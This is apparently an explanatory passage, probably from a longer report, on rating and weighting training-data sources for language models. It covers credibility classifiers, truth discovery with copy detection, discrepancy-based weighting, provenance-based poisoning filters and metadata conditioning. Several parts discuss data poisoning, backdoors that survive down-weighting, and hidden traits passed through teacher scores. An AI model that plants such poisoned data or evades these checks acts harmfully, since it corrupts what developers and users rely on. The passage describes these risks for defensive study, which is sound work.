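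But a test checks only what its author thought to test, so a program can pass every test and still contain a security flaw. Correct answers can also pass on a trait from the teacher, since subliminal learning occurs with code and written reasoning as well as numbers. Using the teacher only as a judge may not prevent this, because *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass through the scores a model gives.

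The teacher's name and a test of its behaviour may not be enough to predict what its students will learn from it. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference for bears. When those statements came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased, but their students acquired much less of the preference. A useful provenance record for synthetic data would therefore include the teacher's base model, its fine-tuning data, and the instructions and filters used to produce the text.

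## Rating sources and deciding how much weight to give them

A provenance record shows which sources a dataset came from, but a developer still has to decide how far to rely on each one. To rate a source, the developer can look at its reputation and writing, compare its claims with those of other sources, compare its data with a small reference set, or train a model with and without it. The developer then turns the rating into a weight, which sets how much the source counts in training. Developers can misjudge a source, or judge it correctly and then fail to use the rating. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates these two errors in language models.

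### Reputation and writing style

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), Ad Fontes Media and NewsGuard publish ratings of news outlets, which a developer can match to the web domains in a dataset. The main difficulty is coverage. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two open lists of mostly unreliable sites and contains 2,672 domains, whereas the web collection C4 has 15.9 million. Even if C4 contained every domain on the merged list, more than 99.9% of its domains would have no rating. When the two lists put a site in different categories, CRED-1 keeps the less credible one. That caution suits a list meant to warn readers, but in a training pipeline it would let a single harsh rating exclude a site.

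*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) notes that MBFC's ratings are contested and centred on English-speaking countries, so it treats agreement with them as agreement with one professional standard, not as proof that an outlet is right. A single score also hides differences between topics, which *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* calls a core limitation of such ratings.

To rate sites that no editor has reviewed, developers can train a classifier on the ratings that exist. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a language model with one billion parameters to give any text a reliability score from 0.1 to 1. They needed many examples with known scores, so they started from the outlet:

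base score = 0.4 × MBFC + 0.35 × Ad Fontes + 0.25 × NewsGuard.

Most of the texts scored above 0.8. To fill the rest of the scale, the researchers generated fake articles and used software to damage real ones in eight ways, then multiplied the base score by a factor for each kind of damage. They set the factors by asking three language models how much of the original information a reader could recover. The table applies some of these factors to an article from an outlet rated 0.9.

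| Change to the article | Factor | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90 |
| Some words repeated | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Words cut down to their stems | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Word order shuffled in places | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Numbers changed or deleted | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Words replaced by their opposites | 0.40 | 0.36 |

On more than 1,100 held-out texts, the classifier's scores were off by 0.09 on average, and it never confused low-scoring texts with high-scoring ones. But these texts were scored by the same method as the training texts, so the result mainly shows that the classifier learned that method. Tests on claims that fact-checkers had judged are more informative. In those tests, the classifier was right 71% to 82% of the time, three to six points better than the best alternative in each test.

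#### Keeping sources apart

Chandra and colleagues put 80% of their sources in the training data and used other sources for validation and testing. Without this separation, the test would have been nearly worthless. Every undamaged BBC article has the same score, so a model trained on some of them could learn to recognise the BBC's house style and give the rest that score. It would do very well on the test but be unable to rate unknown sites, the only ones that need a classifier.

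Separating the sources may not be enough, because a language model may already know an outlet's reputation from pretraining. To guard against this, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) includes 60 domains, out of 300, whose articles all appeared after the tested models were released. Half of these sites did not exist before then. The researchers also asked one model, Llama 3.3, to name the 60 sites from their articles, and it could not. A developer should probably also keep sites that share an owner or run the same news agency stories on the same side of the split.

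Scores near the middle of the scale deserve the least confidence. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests AI agents on invented websites, leaves out sites of medium credibility because models struggled to tell them from good and bad ones. Much of the web probably lies in that middle range.

#### Why polish can pass for truth

A classifier given only the text can detect misspellings, nonsense words and scrambled sentences. It can't detect a wrong vaccine dose unless it has already learned the right one, because "5 ml" reads as smoothly as "0.5 ml". In the table above, a scrambled article and one with false numbers get nearly the same score, even though the scrambled one would mislead hardly anybody and the other could pass as normal journalism.

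Chandra and colleagues also tested simple rules that reward names and numbers, readable sentences, neutral emotion and objective wording. The best combination explained only 4% of the variation in their scores. A careful liar can satisfy all of these rules, and language models have made that easy. Olmo 3's quality classifier has the same weakness.

### Agreement between sources

Another approach looks at what sources claim and ignores how they write. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, define a website's accuracy as the probability that a fact it states is correct. Nobody knows in advance which facts are correct, so their method estimates the facts and the accuracies together:

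1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each question, use the accuracies to compute how probable each answer is.
3. Set each source's new accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) illustrates an earlier version with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Only source 1 is correct for all five.

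| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

If we use only the first three sources and assume that each question has one true answer and n = 5 false ones, a source with accuracy A multiplies the odds of its answer by nA/(1−A), which is 20 when A is 0.8. Two sources place Stonebraker at MIT, so that answer gets 20 × 20 = 400. Berkeley gets 20, and the four answers that no source gave get 1 each. The probability of MIT is therefore 400/424, or 94%. The sources give three different answers for Carey, and each has a probability of 20/63, or 32%.

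Averaging over all five researchers gives new accuracies of 0.83, 0.65 and 0.47. Source 1 therefore gets more weight in the next round, and the probability that Carey works at UCI rises to 59%, compared with 23% for AT&T and 11% for BEA. The method breaks the three-way tie correctly without any trusted data because source 1 agreed with the others more often on the remaining questions.

#### How copying defeats the method

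Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added an error. If the method includes them and treats all five as independent, one round from the same starting point gives source 3 an accuracy of 0.98 and source 1 0.42. Source 1, the only one with no mistakes, now looks like one of the worst, and later rounds start from those ratings. A simple vote does no better, getting DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

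Shared mistakes can reveal that one source copied another. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources will often agree when they are right but rarely make the same error. Suppose two sources are each right 40% of the time, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. With five equally likely wrong answers, the probability that both make the same error is 0.6 × 0.6/5 = 0.07 if they are independent and about 0.49 if one copies. Each shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about seven, while a shared correct answer only about doubles them. The method can then count a copied answer as a fraction of a vote.

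Dong and colleagues tried this on 877 online bookstores, which often listed different authors for the same computer science book. They checked 100 books against the covers.

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting stores by accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with similar lists supporting each other | 89% |

Discounting copies helped more than rating the stores. Being copied was not a sign of quality, since a vote among the ten most-copied stores was right for only 58% of the books.

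Copy detection has to run from the first round. Otherwise copied errors win the early votes, and the method then treats them as shared truths, which are weak evidence of copying. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), detection based on shared mistakes also fails when the copied source is accurate, because it has few mistakes to copy. Detection can also go wrong when sites copy in a chain or when several copy from the same site.

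#### At the scale of the web

Knowledge-Based Trust applied the basic idea to 2.8 billion statements that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages. The programs made far more mistakes than the pages did, and a simple model would attribute those mistakes to the pages. In one example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two do not mention it, but five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 readings of "American" and 12 of "Kenyan". Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the accuracy of each program as well as each page, so that a reading from a poor program counts for less and does not damage the page's rating. Developers who train on text from scanned documents have a similar problem, as "vegetative electron microscopy" showed.

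The resulting ratings were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page. Gossip sites often have a high PageRank and some obscure sites are very accurate, so links are a poor substitute for checking facts.

But the method could rate only 5.6 million of 26 million websites, because it needed at least five usable statements from each. More than a billion pages yielded just one statement each. The researchers merged small pages from the same site to get more evidence, but a site that offers advice or argument may contain few statements of the form "person, nationality, country" however many pages it has. They also didn't account for sites copying from one another. Checking for copying means comparing sites in pairs, and while 877 bookstores make about 385,000 pairs, 5.6 million websites make nearly 16 trillion. In 2015, Dong and colleagues described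 copy detection at web scale as an open problem.

The error in the estimated probabilities fell by roughly half when each source's initial accuracy was based on a comparison with Freebase, a trusted public database of facts, instead of being set to 0.8. Freebase also supplied many of the answers used in the test, so the true gain may be smaller.

### Comparison with a reference set

A developer with some trusted data can compare each source with it directly. Konstantinov and Lampert use the discrepancy described earlier, but measure it between each source i and the reference set:

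d_i = max over h of |error of h on source i − error of h on the reference set|,

where h is any model of the chosen type. If somebody had reversed every yes-or-no label in a source, a model with 10% errors on the reference set would have 90% errors on the source, and the discrepancy would be at least 0.80. For questions with two possible answers, the developer can estimate d_i by flipping the labels in one dataset, merging it with the other and training a model on the result. That training looks for a model that is right on one dataset and wrong on the other.

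The developer then chooses weights α_i that add up to 1 and make this total as small as possible:

Σ α_i·d_i + λ·√(Σ α_i²/m_i).

Here m_i is the number of examples from source i. The first term is low when most of the weight is on sources that resemble the reference set. The second is low when the weight is spread over many examples, which reduces errors caused by chance. The number λ balances the two, and the developer picks it by testing different values on the reference set.

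#### A worked example

Suppose source A has 1,000 examples and a discrepancy of 0.02, source B has 10,000 and 0.05, and source C has 100,000 and 0.40. Let λ be 2.

| Choice | Weights for A, B, C | Discrepancy term | Sample-size term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly B, some A | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.064 |
| B alone | 0, 1, 0 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| A alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
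| In proportion to size | 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 0.365 | 0.006 | 0.37 |

The cleanest source is too small to be the best choice by itself. Merging all the sources is far worse, because C supplies 90% of the examples. Under the first set of weights, A has a third of B's weight but only a tenth as many examples, so each example from A counts more than three times as much as one from B.

Calculus gives a simple rule for the best weights. A source gets some weight only if its discrepancy is below the lowest possible total, here 0.064. Its weight is then proportional to its size multiplied by the gap between its discrepancy and that total. C gets no weight, and would get none even with ten times as many examples. The weights depend heavily on λ. Below about 0.95, only A gets any weight, and above about 37, C starts to get some.

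#### What the experiments found

Konstantinov and Lampert first tried the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products, where the model had to decide whether a review was positive. For each product, they used 100 of its reviews as the reference set and 100 reviews of every other product as the untrusted sources.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy weights | 28.9% |
| Adjusting each source's data to a common scale | 29.8% |
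| Reference set only | 30.1% |
| All data merged | 31.2% |
| Median of separately trained models | 32.5% |

The gain over the reference set alone is only 1.2 points, but that is several times the uncertainty. Merging all the data was worse than using 100 good reviews, even though nobody had tampered with it, because reviews of USB sticks are a poor guide to reviews of novels.

In a second test, they divided animal photos into 60 groups of 500, kept one as the reference set and corrupted some of the others, for example by changing labels or blurring pictures. The test covered 85 questions about the animals and six kinds of corruption, 510 cases in all. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, discrepancy weighting clearly beat merging all the data in 468 cases and using the reference set alone in 442. It was never clearly worse than either. Methods based on medians did reasonably well until about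 half the sources were corrupted and then failed, as expected of any method that relies on a majority.

This is good evidence for the method, but the test was easy. The models were linear and took a short list of numbers as input for each review or photo. For a large neural network, nobody can search all possible parameter settings for the one with the biggest gap. The corruption was also crude, and an attacker who knew the method could try to make data that shifts the model while staying close to the reference set. A backdoor would also barely change the discrepancy.

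The reference set limits how accurately sources can be rated. When a model is wrong 30% of the time, an estimate of its error rate from 100 examples is typically off by four or five percentage points, so a set that small cannot reliably detect discrepancies like 0.02 or 0.05. Gaps in the reference set also become gaps in the model. If the set contains no notes from rural clinics, accurate notes from one may look like bad data.

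### Effect on the trained model

The most direct test of a source is a source ablation, which measures whether the model gets better without it. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) turned this test into an automatic filter. The method groups untrusted examples by a provenance feature, such as the sensor, user account or software version that produced them. It trains one model on all the untrusted data and another without one group, then tests both on trusted data. If the model without the group does better, the method permanently removes that group before moving on to the next.

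Testing examples in groups has two advantages over testing them one at a time. The effect of bad data is easier to detect, because a hundred bad examples from the same hacked sensor can visibly change a model, while one among a thousand hardly changes it. The developer also has to retrain only once per group instead of once per example.

#### Without trusted data

Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for developers who have no trusted data:

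1. Randomly put half of each group's examples in a training set and half in an evaluation set.
2. Train one model on the whole training set and another without the group under examination.
3. Test both on the evaluation set, leaving out that group's examples there too.
4. If the model without the group does better, remove the group from both sets.

Leaving the group out of the evaluation set keeps a bad source's own data from making it look useful. In a small simulation, removing a poisoned group from training lowered accuracy from 82% to 78% when the evaluation set still contained the group's false examples, so the method would have kept it. When the evaluation set excluded those examples, removing the group raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. There is little other evidence for the version without trusted data, and the researchers left a fuller test for later. That version also depends on the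 remaining groups' data being mostly sound, since accuracy is measured against it.

#### Results with trusted data

The main tests simulated devices that each supply either only good data or only poisoned data. The table shows accuracy when each device supplies 50 examples. RONI, the comparison method, evaluates each example individually.

| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Provenance groups | Perfect detection |
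|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Grouping helps a lot when an attack is heavy, although the uneven results suggest considerable noise. With 10% of devices compromised, it did worse than no defence, probably because the method removes a group whenever the model scores even slightly better without it. For a harmless group, any difference in score is due to chance, so the filter will remove good devices along with bad ones. A developer could require an improvement larger than the usual difference between two training runs.

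The method also needed a lot of trusted data. In a test with 1,000 training examples, it beat having no defence only once the trusted set reached 120 examples, and it came close to perfect detection at 280. In another test, on handwritten digits, the training set had 120 examples and the trusted set was usually the same size. With that much trusted data, a developer might do just as well by training on it directly, but the comparison did not include this option.

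Like any source ablation, this method can miss false data that several sources share, because removing one source leaves the same data in the others. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently. The method can also miss backdoors, because trusted test data will not normally contain the trigger. Retraining once for each of millions of domains is infeasible even with small models, so a developer would have to sort domains into broad groups.

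### Carrying trust scores into training

Two recent proposals go beyond rating sources before training. One combines several ratings into a weight for every example, and the other tracks trust inside the model.

#### ANML

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, multiply four numbers between 0 and 1:

weight = q × v × r × T.

Here q measures how closely an example's effect on the model resembles that of other examples, v whether anyone has verified the data, r the contributor's track record, and T how recent the data is. The researchers suggest a v of 0.80–0.90 for a peer-reviewed publication and 0.20–0.30 for data that only its contributor vouches for.

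On a set of 178 wines with 30% bad labels, the reported error fell from 26.0% with equal weights to 12.4% using q alone, and to 4.6% using q, v and r. But the researchers generated the ratings rather than taking them from a real verification or reputation system, and they mostly gave good contributors good credentials. The experiment therefore shows how useful accurate ratings would be, but it didn't test whether anyone can produce them.

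In their own tests, the ratings helped only if they had a correlation above about 0.5 with true quality. Random ratings nearly doubled the error compared with using q alone. When 40% of attackers had faked good credentials, a version that averages the signals instead of multiplying them had an error of 20.5%, against 9.3% for q alone. A safer version, which ignores credentials when they do not correlate with q, matched the 9.3%. But q is not always a safe fallback. On one set of 20,000 examples, using q alone gave an error of 34.1%, compared with 29.3% when every example had equal weight. On the two largest datasets, the full method improved on equal weights by only 0.5 and 1.6 points.

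A more convincing result is that it helps to know which contributor each example came from. The researchers gave some contributors' images wrong labels and varied how easily the errors could be mistaken for honest ones. When the errors were obvious, rating each example separately improved results by 58%, and rating whole contributors improved them by 74%. When the errors were subtle, the figures were 17% and 88%. Many odd labels from the same contributor form a pattern that is hard to see when each label is judged separately. This was a small simulation with ten contributors, four of them malicious, but the reasoning does not depend on invented credentials.

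#### PaTAS

Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, do not change how a model learns. Their system runs beside a neural network and estimates how far each parameter, and each answer, rests on reliable data. It expresses trust as three numbers that add up to 1: trust, distrust and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence in favour and s against, these are

r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2).

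A source that passed six checks and failed two would get 0.6 for trust, 0.2 for distrust and 0.2 for uncertainty. After 60 passes and 20 failures, uncertainty falls to about 0.02. A source that nobody has checked gets 0, 0 and 1. A single score cannot distinguish that source from one that has failed every check.

In one test, the researchers trained a small network to read handwritten digits but gave it poisoned examples of the digit 6. The network still read clean 6s correctly 97.6% of the time, about as well as clean 3s. Its trust score was 0.50 for the 6s and 0.88 for the 3s, so the score revealed a weakness that accuracy did not. However, the researchers had told the system which labels and pixels to distrust.

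In another test, which used no such information, flipping 10% of the training labels lowered the trust score from 0.998 to 0.682, but flipping 50% gave almost exactly the same score. The system could detect corruption but not measure its extent. A simpler check, counting how often a model's confident predictions differ from its training labels, estimated the amount of corruption quite accurately, though it requires keeping the training data.

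Ouattara and colleagues tested only small networks and left the architecture used in today's language models for future work. PaTAS also needs ratings as input, so it does not solve the problem of how to rate sources. For now, its way of recording uncertainty is more useful to a developer of large models than the full system.

### Dropping a source or giving it less weight

Dropping a source removes all of its influence, good and bad. This makes sense for a source that someone has deliberately corrupted because, as explained earlier, a backdoor can survive even when the source is given less weight.

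It is usually better to give a mediocre source less weight than to drop it. Doing so keeps facts and styles that appear nowhere else, and a wrong rating does less damage. Dropping data can also reduce accuracy. When the wine set contained no bad data, discarding the lowest-rated 30% of examples raised the error from 1.9% to 2.9%. Zahn and colleagues suggest that developers who expect little bad data should sample examples in proportion to their weights instead of discarding the lowest-rated ones.

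The discrepancy formula can both drop distant sources and share the weight among the others. Its weights apply to whole sources, though, and a small source with a high weight may appear many times in training. A language model can memorise text repeated too often in training, so a developer would need to cap the number of repeats.

A source can also be worth repairing. Thakur and colleagues found wrong labels in search data, and correcting them worked better than removing the examples. Correcting labels requires knowing which examples are wrong, and a rating of the whole source does not identify them.

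### Who loses out

All of these methods work better for large, familiar sources. Suppose a developer can check only five facts on a small site. If 95% of the site's facts are correct, there is still a 23% chance that at least one of the five is wrong, which would give the site a score of 80% or less. A site that is right only 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting all five right, so the developer could rank the two in the wrong order.

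New contributors have a similar problem. Under ANML's suggested values, someone with no track record who submits unverified data might have v = 0.25 and r = 0.4, which multiply to 0.10. A leading contributor with a peer-reviewed dataset might have 0.85 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.77. The newcomer's data would count for about an eighth as much even if both datasets were equally correct, and a cut-off could remove it entirely. Zahn and colleagues propose a minimum reputation of 0.4 for a contributor's first ten submissions, but have not tested how well this works.

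Unfamiliar sources can get too little weight, however large they are. In the worked example, a source with a discrepancy of 0.07 would get no weight, whether the difference came from errors or from correct data about patients missing from the reference set. A text classifier may give lower ratings to dialect or a second-language writer's grammar. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their damaged examples may favour Western norms and that text in other languages needs separate checks.

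Removing low-rated sources could cause the greatest losses in small languages. Bible and Wikipedia sites dominate the data for most languages in *FineWeb2*. A developer who rated Bible sites low as a poor fit for everyday questions might remove most of the text in some of these languages. A single cut-off for the whole collection would hide this loss, because these languages together make up a small part of it.

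A developer can limit the damage by storing the amount of evidence beside each rating, as PaTAS does, and by distinguishing unknown sources from bad ones. The developer could give unknown sources a moderate default weight until someone has checked a sample. They could also set separate cut-offs for each language and topic and, before deleting anything, count how much text each group would lose. Adding examples from low-scoring groups to the reference set would show whether their data is wrong or only different.

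## Telling the model where its data came from

A developer can also label every training document with its source, so that the model can work out from the text which sources are worth learning from. This requires no source ratings, so it could cover the millions of small domains that nobody has reviewed. In some experiments, labels seem to help models learn faster, but it is much less certain that they lead a model to believe reliable sources over unreliable ones.

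### Putting the domain name first

The usual method is metadata conditioning, which means putting information about a document in front of its text. The version that Gao and colleagues developed, called MeCo, has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with its web domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads the domain, but the loss covers only the document's own text, so the model is not learning to predict addresses.
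2. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels, so that the model also works for users who don't supply one.

A model trained with labels also needs some unlabelled documents to do well on questions without labels. On ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, a model that saw labels throughout training averaged 50.3% when the questions had none, while an ordinary model averaged 55.7%. MeCo, which saves the unlabelled documents for a second stage at the end, averaged 56.7%. Mixing them in from the beginning worked nearly as well, at 56.4%.

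These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, the filtered web corpus described earlier. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with 33% less data. The gain in percentage points is small and uneven. MeCo was 5.2 points better on one set of science questions but about 1 to 1.5 points worse on three of the other tests.

Gao and colleagues had the resources to run each experiment only once. To see how much scores vary by chance, they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run with three different sets of text, and the averages varied by about 0.1 points. This leaves out any variation from the first nine-tenths of training, so the real noise could be larger. MeCo's consistent gains are more convincing. It scored higher every time, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, with four model sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters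 and with two other web datasets.

MeCo was no better at predicting text. Its perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens, so a developer who compared only the loss would have missed the benefit.

### Choosing a label at use time

Training this way shows a model how text differs from site to site, so a user can influence the answer by putting a domain in front of the question. Gao and colleagues tried this with 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table shows MeCo's accuracy on four tests with no worked examples in the prompt.

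| Domain before the question | Easy science | Harder science | Common sense | Science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

Each test has about 1,000 questions, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. The 7.3-point gap between the two sites on common sense is too large to be chance.

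The domain can be made up. The researchers invented one for each of their ten tests, such as "factquizmaster.com", without trying out alternatives. The invented domains raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the ordinary model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%. Presumably the model responded to the words inside the invented names.

This does not show that MeCo had learned which sites are accurate. Fact Monster and 4chan also differ in format and subject matter, and a name like "factquizmaster.com" may lead the model to expect a quiz. One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On that test, an invented fact-checking domain raised MeCo's score from 38.5% to 40.1% and the ordinary model's from 35.2% to 37.1%, so the label helped just as much without metadata conditioning.

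Labels also affect tone. When the models wrote freely after being given Wikipedia's domain, an automatic classifier rated their text as less toxic than what they wrote without it, though less toxic text isn't necessarily more accurate. The drop in toxicity was larger for MeCo.

### Why scrambled names work as well

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random code, using the same code for every page from a site. The average score was still 56.7%. Evidently the labels only had to mark which pages belonged together, and did not have to identify a page as coming from Wikipedia.

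Short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well, at 56.6%. A topic label puts careful and careless biographies in the same group, so its benefit cannot come from a site's reputation. Metadata conditioning may work mostly by grouping similar documents.

The scrambled codes do not rule out reputation as an explanation, however. A code hides the reputation a site already has, but a model could still learn over thousands of pages that text with a certain code tends to contain facts that also appear elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their experiments do not distinguish: the model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents, or the labels may help it organise what it learns without any judgement of quality.

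Labels on small sites seem to matter too. When the researchers kept labels for only the most common domains and marked the rest "unknown", the model lost 0.3 to 0.4 points of its one-point gain. This is encouraging, because small sites are the hardest to rate from outside. The labels need to be specific, since using only the ending of the address, such as "org", cut the gain in half.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with junk text support the idea that models can learn which groups to prioritise. With junk in the training data, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it would have without any. When the researchers put the same special token before every useful document, it stored about half as much. They didn't specify what the token meant, so the model had to learn during training that the text after it was worth storing.

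The experiment shows that a marker can help a model learn which text is worth memorising, but because the junk was as true as the useful text, it doesn't test whether the model can learn which text is correct.

### Which labels help

Two studies from EPFL, a Swiss university, compared different kinds of label. The first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. It tested full web addresses, whole-number quality scores, and labels for 576 combinations of topic and format. Only the addresses helped, and a model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

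That benefit depended on the prompt. When each question came with five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, and the ordinary model averaged 46.7%. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. A longer prompt may give the model more clues about what kind of text it is reading, which would partly replace the missing label.

Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo and found no improvement, with the average again at 46.7%. They used different data, a different model and different testing software, any of which could explain the different result. Still, the 33% saving should not be treated as a general rule, because a second team could not reproduce it.

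Later that year, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) revised the conclusion that only URLs speed up training. The first study's quality scores had been too coarse, because the dataset had already dropped low-scoring pages, leaving only three possible values. Two-digit scores did help, and so did open-ended descriptions of a page's topic and format.

The table compares these results with MeCo's. The two teams used different tests, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

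| Label before each document | Gao and colleagues | Fan and colleagues, later study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 46.7% |
| Domain | 56.7% | 47.2% |
| Full web address | 56.8% | 47.7% |
| Scrambled domain | 56.7% | Not tested |
| Open-ended topic description | 56.6% | 47.3% |
| One of 576 topic and format labels | Not tested | 46.7% |
| Quality score, three values | Not tested | 46.6% |
| Quality score, two digits | Not tested | 47.3% |
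| The same five blank tokens every time | Not tested | 47.1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because its five tokens contained no information about sources. They were new to the model, had no meaning and were identical for every document. Yet they produced a gain of 0.4 points, compared with one point for full addresses. Fan and colleagues found that the model used the tokens differently when reading high-quality and low-quality text, as if they were quality labels. Some of the benefit of metadata conditioning may therefore not come from information about provenance.

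Full addresses helped more than domains in the later study, but hardly more in MeCo. The rest of an address often contains the page's title, which shows its subject, but the domain is the relevant part for judging a publisher. Combining labels doesn't necessarily help, since a model given both addresses and two-digit quality scores ended up no better than one trained on plain text.

The first of the two studies also shows how a label can change what a model writes without making it more accurate. The researchers strengthened a label's influence by changing the score the model gives each possible next token:

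score = s₀ + γ(s₁ − s₀).

Here s₀ is the token's score without the label and s₁ its score with the label. A γ of 0 ignores the label, a γ of 1 uses it normally, and a larger value exaggerates its effect. With γ at 1.5 and the domain of a medical news site as the label, a small model completed "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin and the X-ray. Insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg, so the label made the model sound like a medical site without giving it medical knowledge.

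### Learning which source to believe

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model believes one source more than another, which none of the studies above did. The researchers invented the sources and controlled how reliable each one was. Their main model was Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters.

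The researchers took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then wrote short definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a name. The tags were random strings of six characters, and each stood for a source. The experiment went like this, calling the tags A and B:

1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases, all as separate documents. About 1,000 people had definitions with tag A, which always fitted the answers. If a definition said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers said that "xyz" was a queen.
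2. In the same stage, another 1,000 people had definitions with tag B, which never fitted. If a definition said that "abc" was Socrates, the answers about "abc" described somebody else.
3. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, about 320 with each tag, and saw no questions.
4. The researchers then asked about the new aliases, counting an answer as right if it matched the definition, whichever tag the definition had.

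The model answered better when the definition had tag A. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs. Because the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned the difference in the first stage.

The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had apparently learned them to the same degree, but it made more use of those with tag A when it answered questions. The second stage of training contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned how much to learn from each source even though nobody designed the training to teach that.

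#### What strengthens or weakens the effect

**Model size.** Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size, partly because the test depends on facts about famous people and larger models have learned more of them. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in an image model and, weakly, in a small language model without pretraining. Results for T5 were hard to interpret.

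The researchers also made the tags less reliable. When half of the definitions with each tag were right, the model treated both tags alike. The more accurately a tag predicted whether a definition was right, the more differently the model treated the two tags.

When the tags were 95% accurate, the model adopted the few false definitions with tag A more than the few true ones with tag B, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted those false definitions. If models treat real sources the same way, an occasional error in a good newspaper would mislead a model more than the same error on a gossip site, and the model would learn less from a correct report on the gossip site.

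**Batch size.** A batch is the group of examples used for each update to the parameters. Larger batches weakened the effect, and when a batch contained nearly the whole dataset, the effect practically disappeared. But the model's answers also got worse in general, so larger batches may have weakened the effect only indirectly.

When a definition gave the name before the alias, the model could not answer direct questions about who the alias referred to, and the tags made no difference. This fits earlier findings that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

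In all of these experiments, a tag counted as reliable because its definitions agreed with the rest of the training data. On the web, a site that repeats a popular conspiracy theory would also agree with a lot of other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could be misled in this way, by accident or on purpose. Methods that rate sources by agreement have the same weakness when sources copy each other. Someone who buys an expired domain might also inherit any trust a model has learned to place in its name.

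#### A tag the model had never seen

The second stage also included definitions with a third tag, C, which had not appeared in the first. If the model had learned to trust A and distrust B, it should have done better with C than with B, but worse than with A. But on direct questions, such as "What is the name of xyz?", the model did better with C than with A.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with A, as expected. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn to discount a bad source than that it gives extra weight to a good one. They also give no reason to expect a model to be cautious about unfamiliar sources.

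#### Two possible mechanisms

One explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the model's loss on that example fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. If g_d is the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias, a small training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

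−η · (g_d · g_q).

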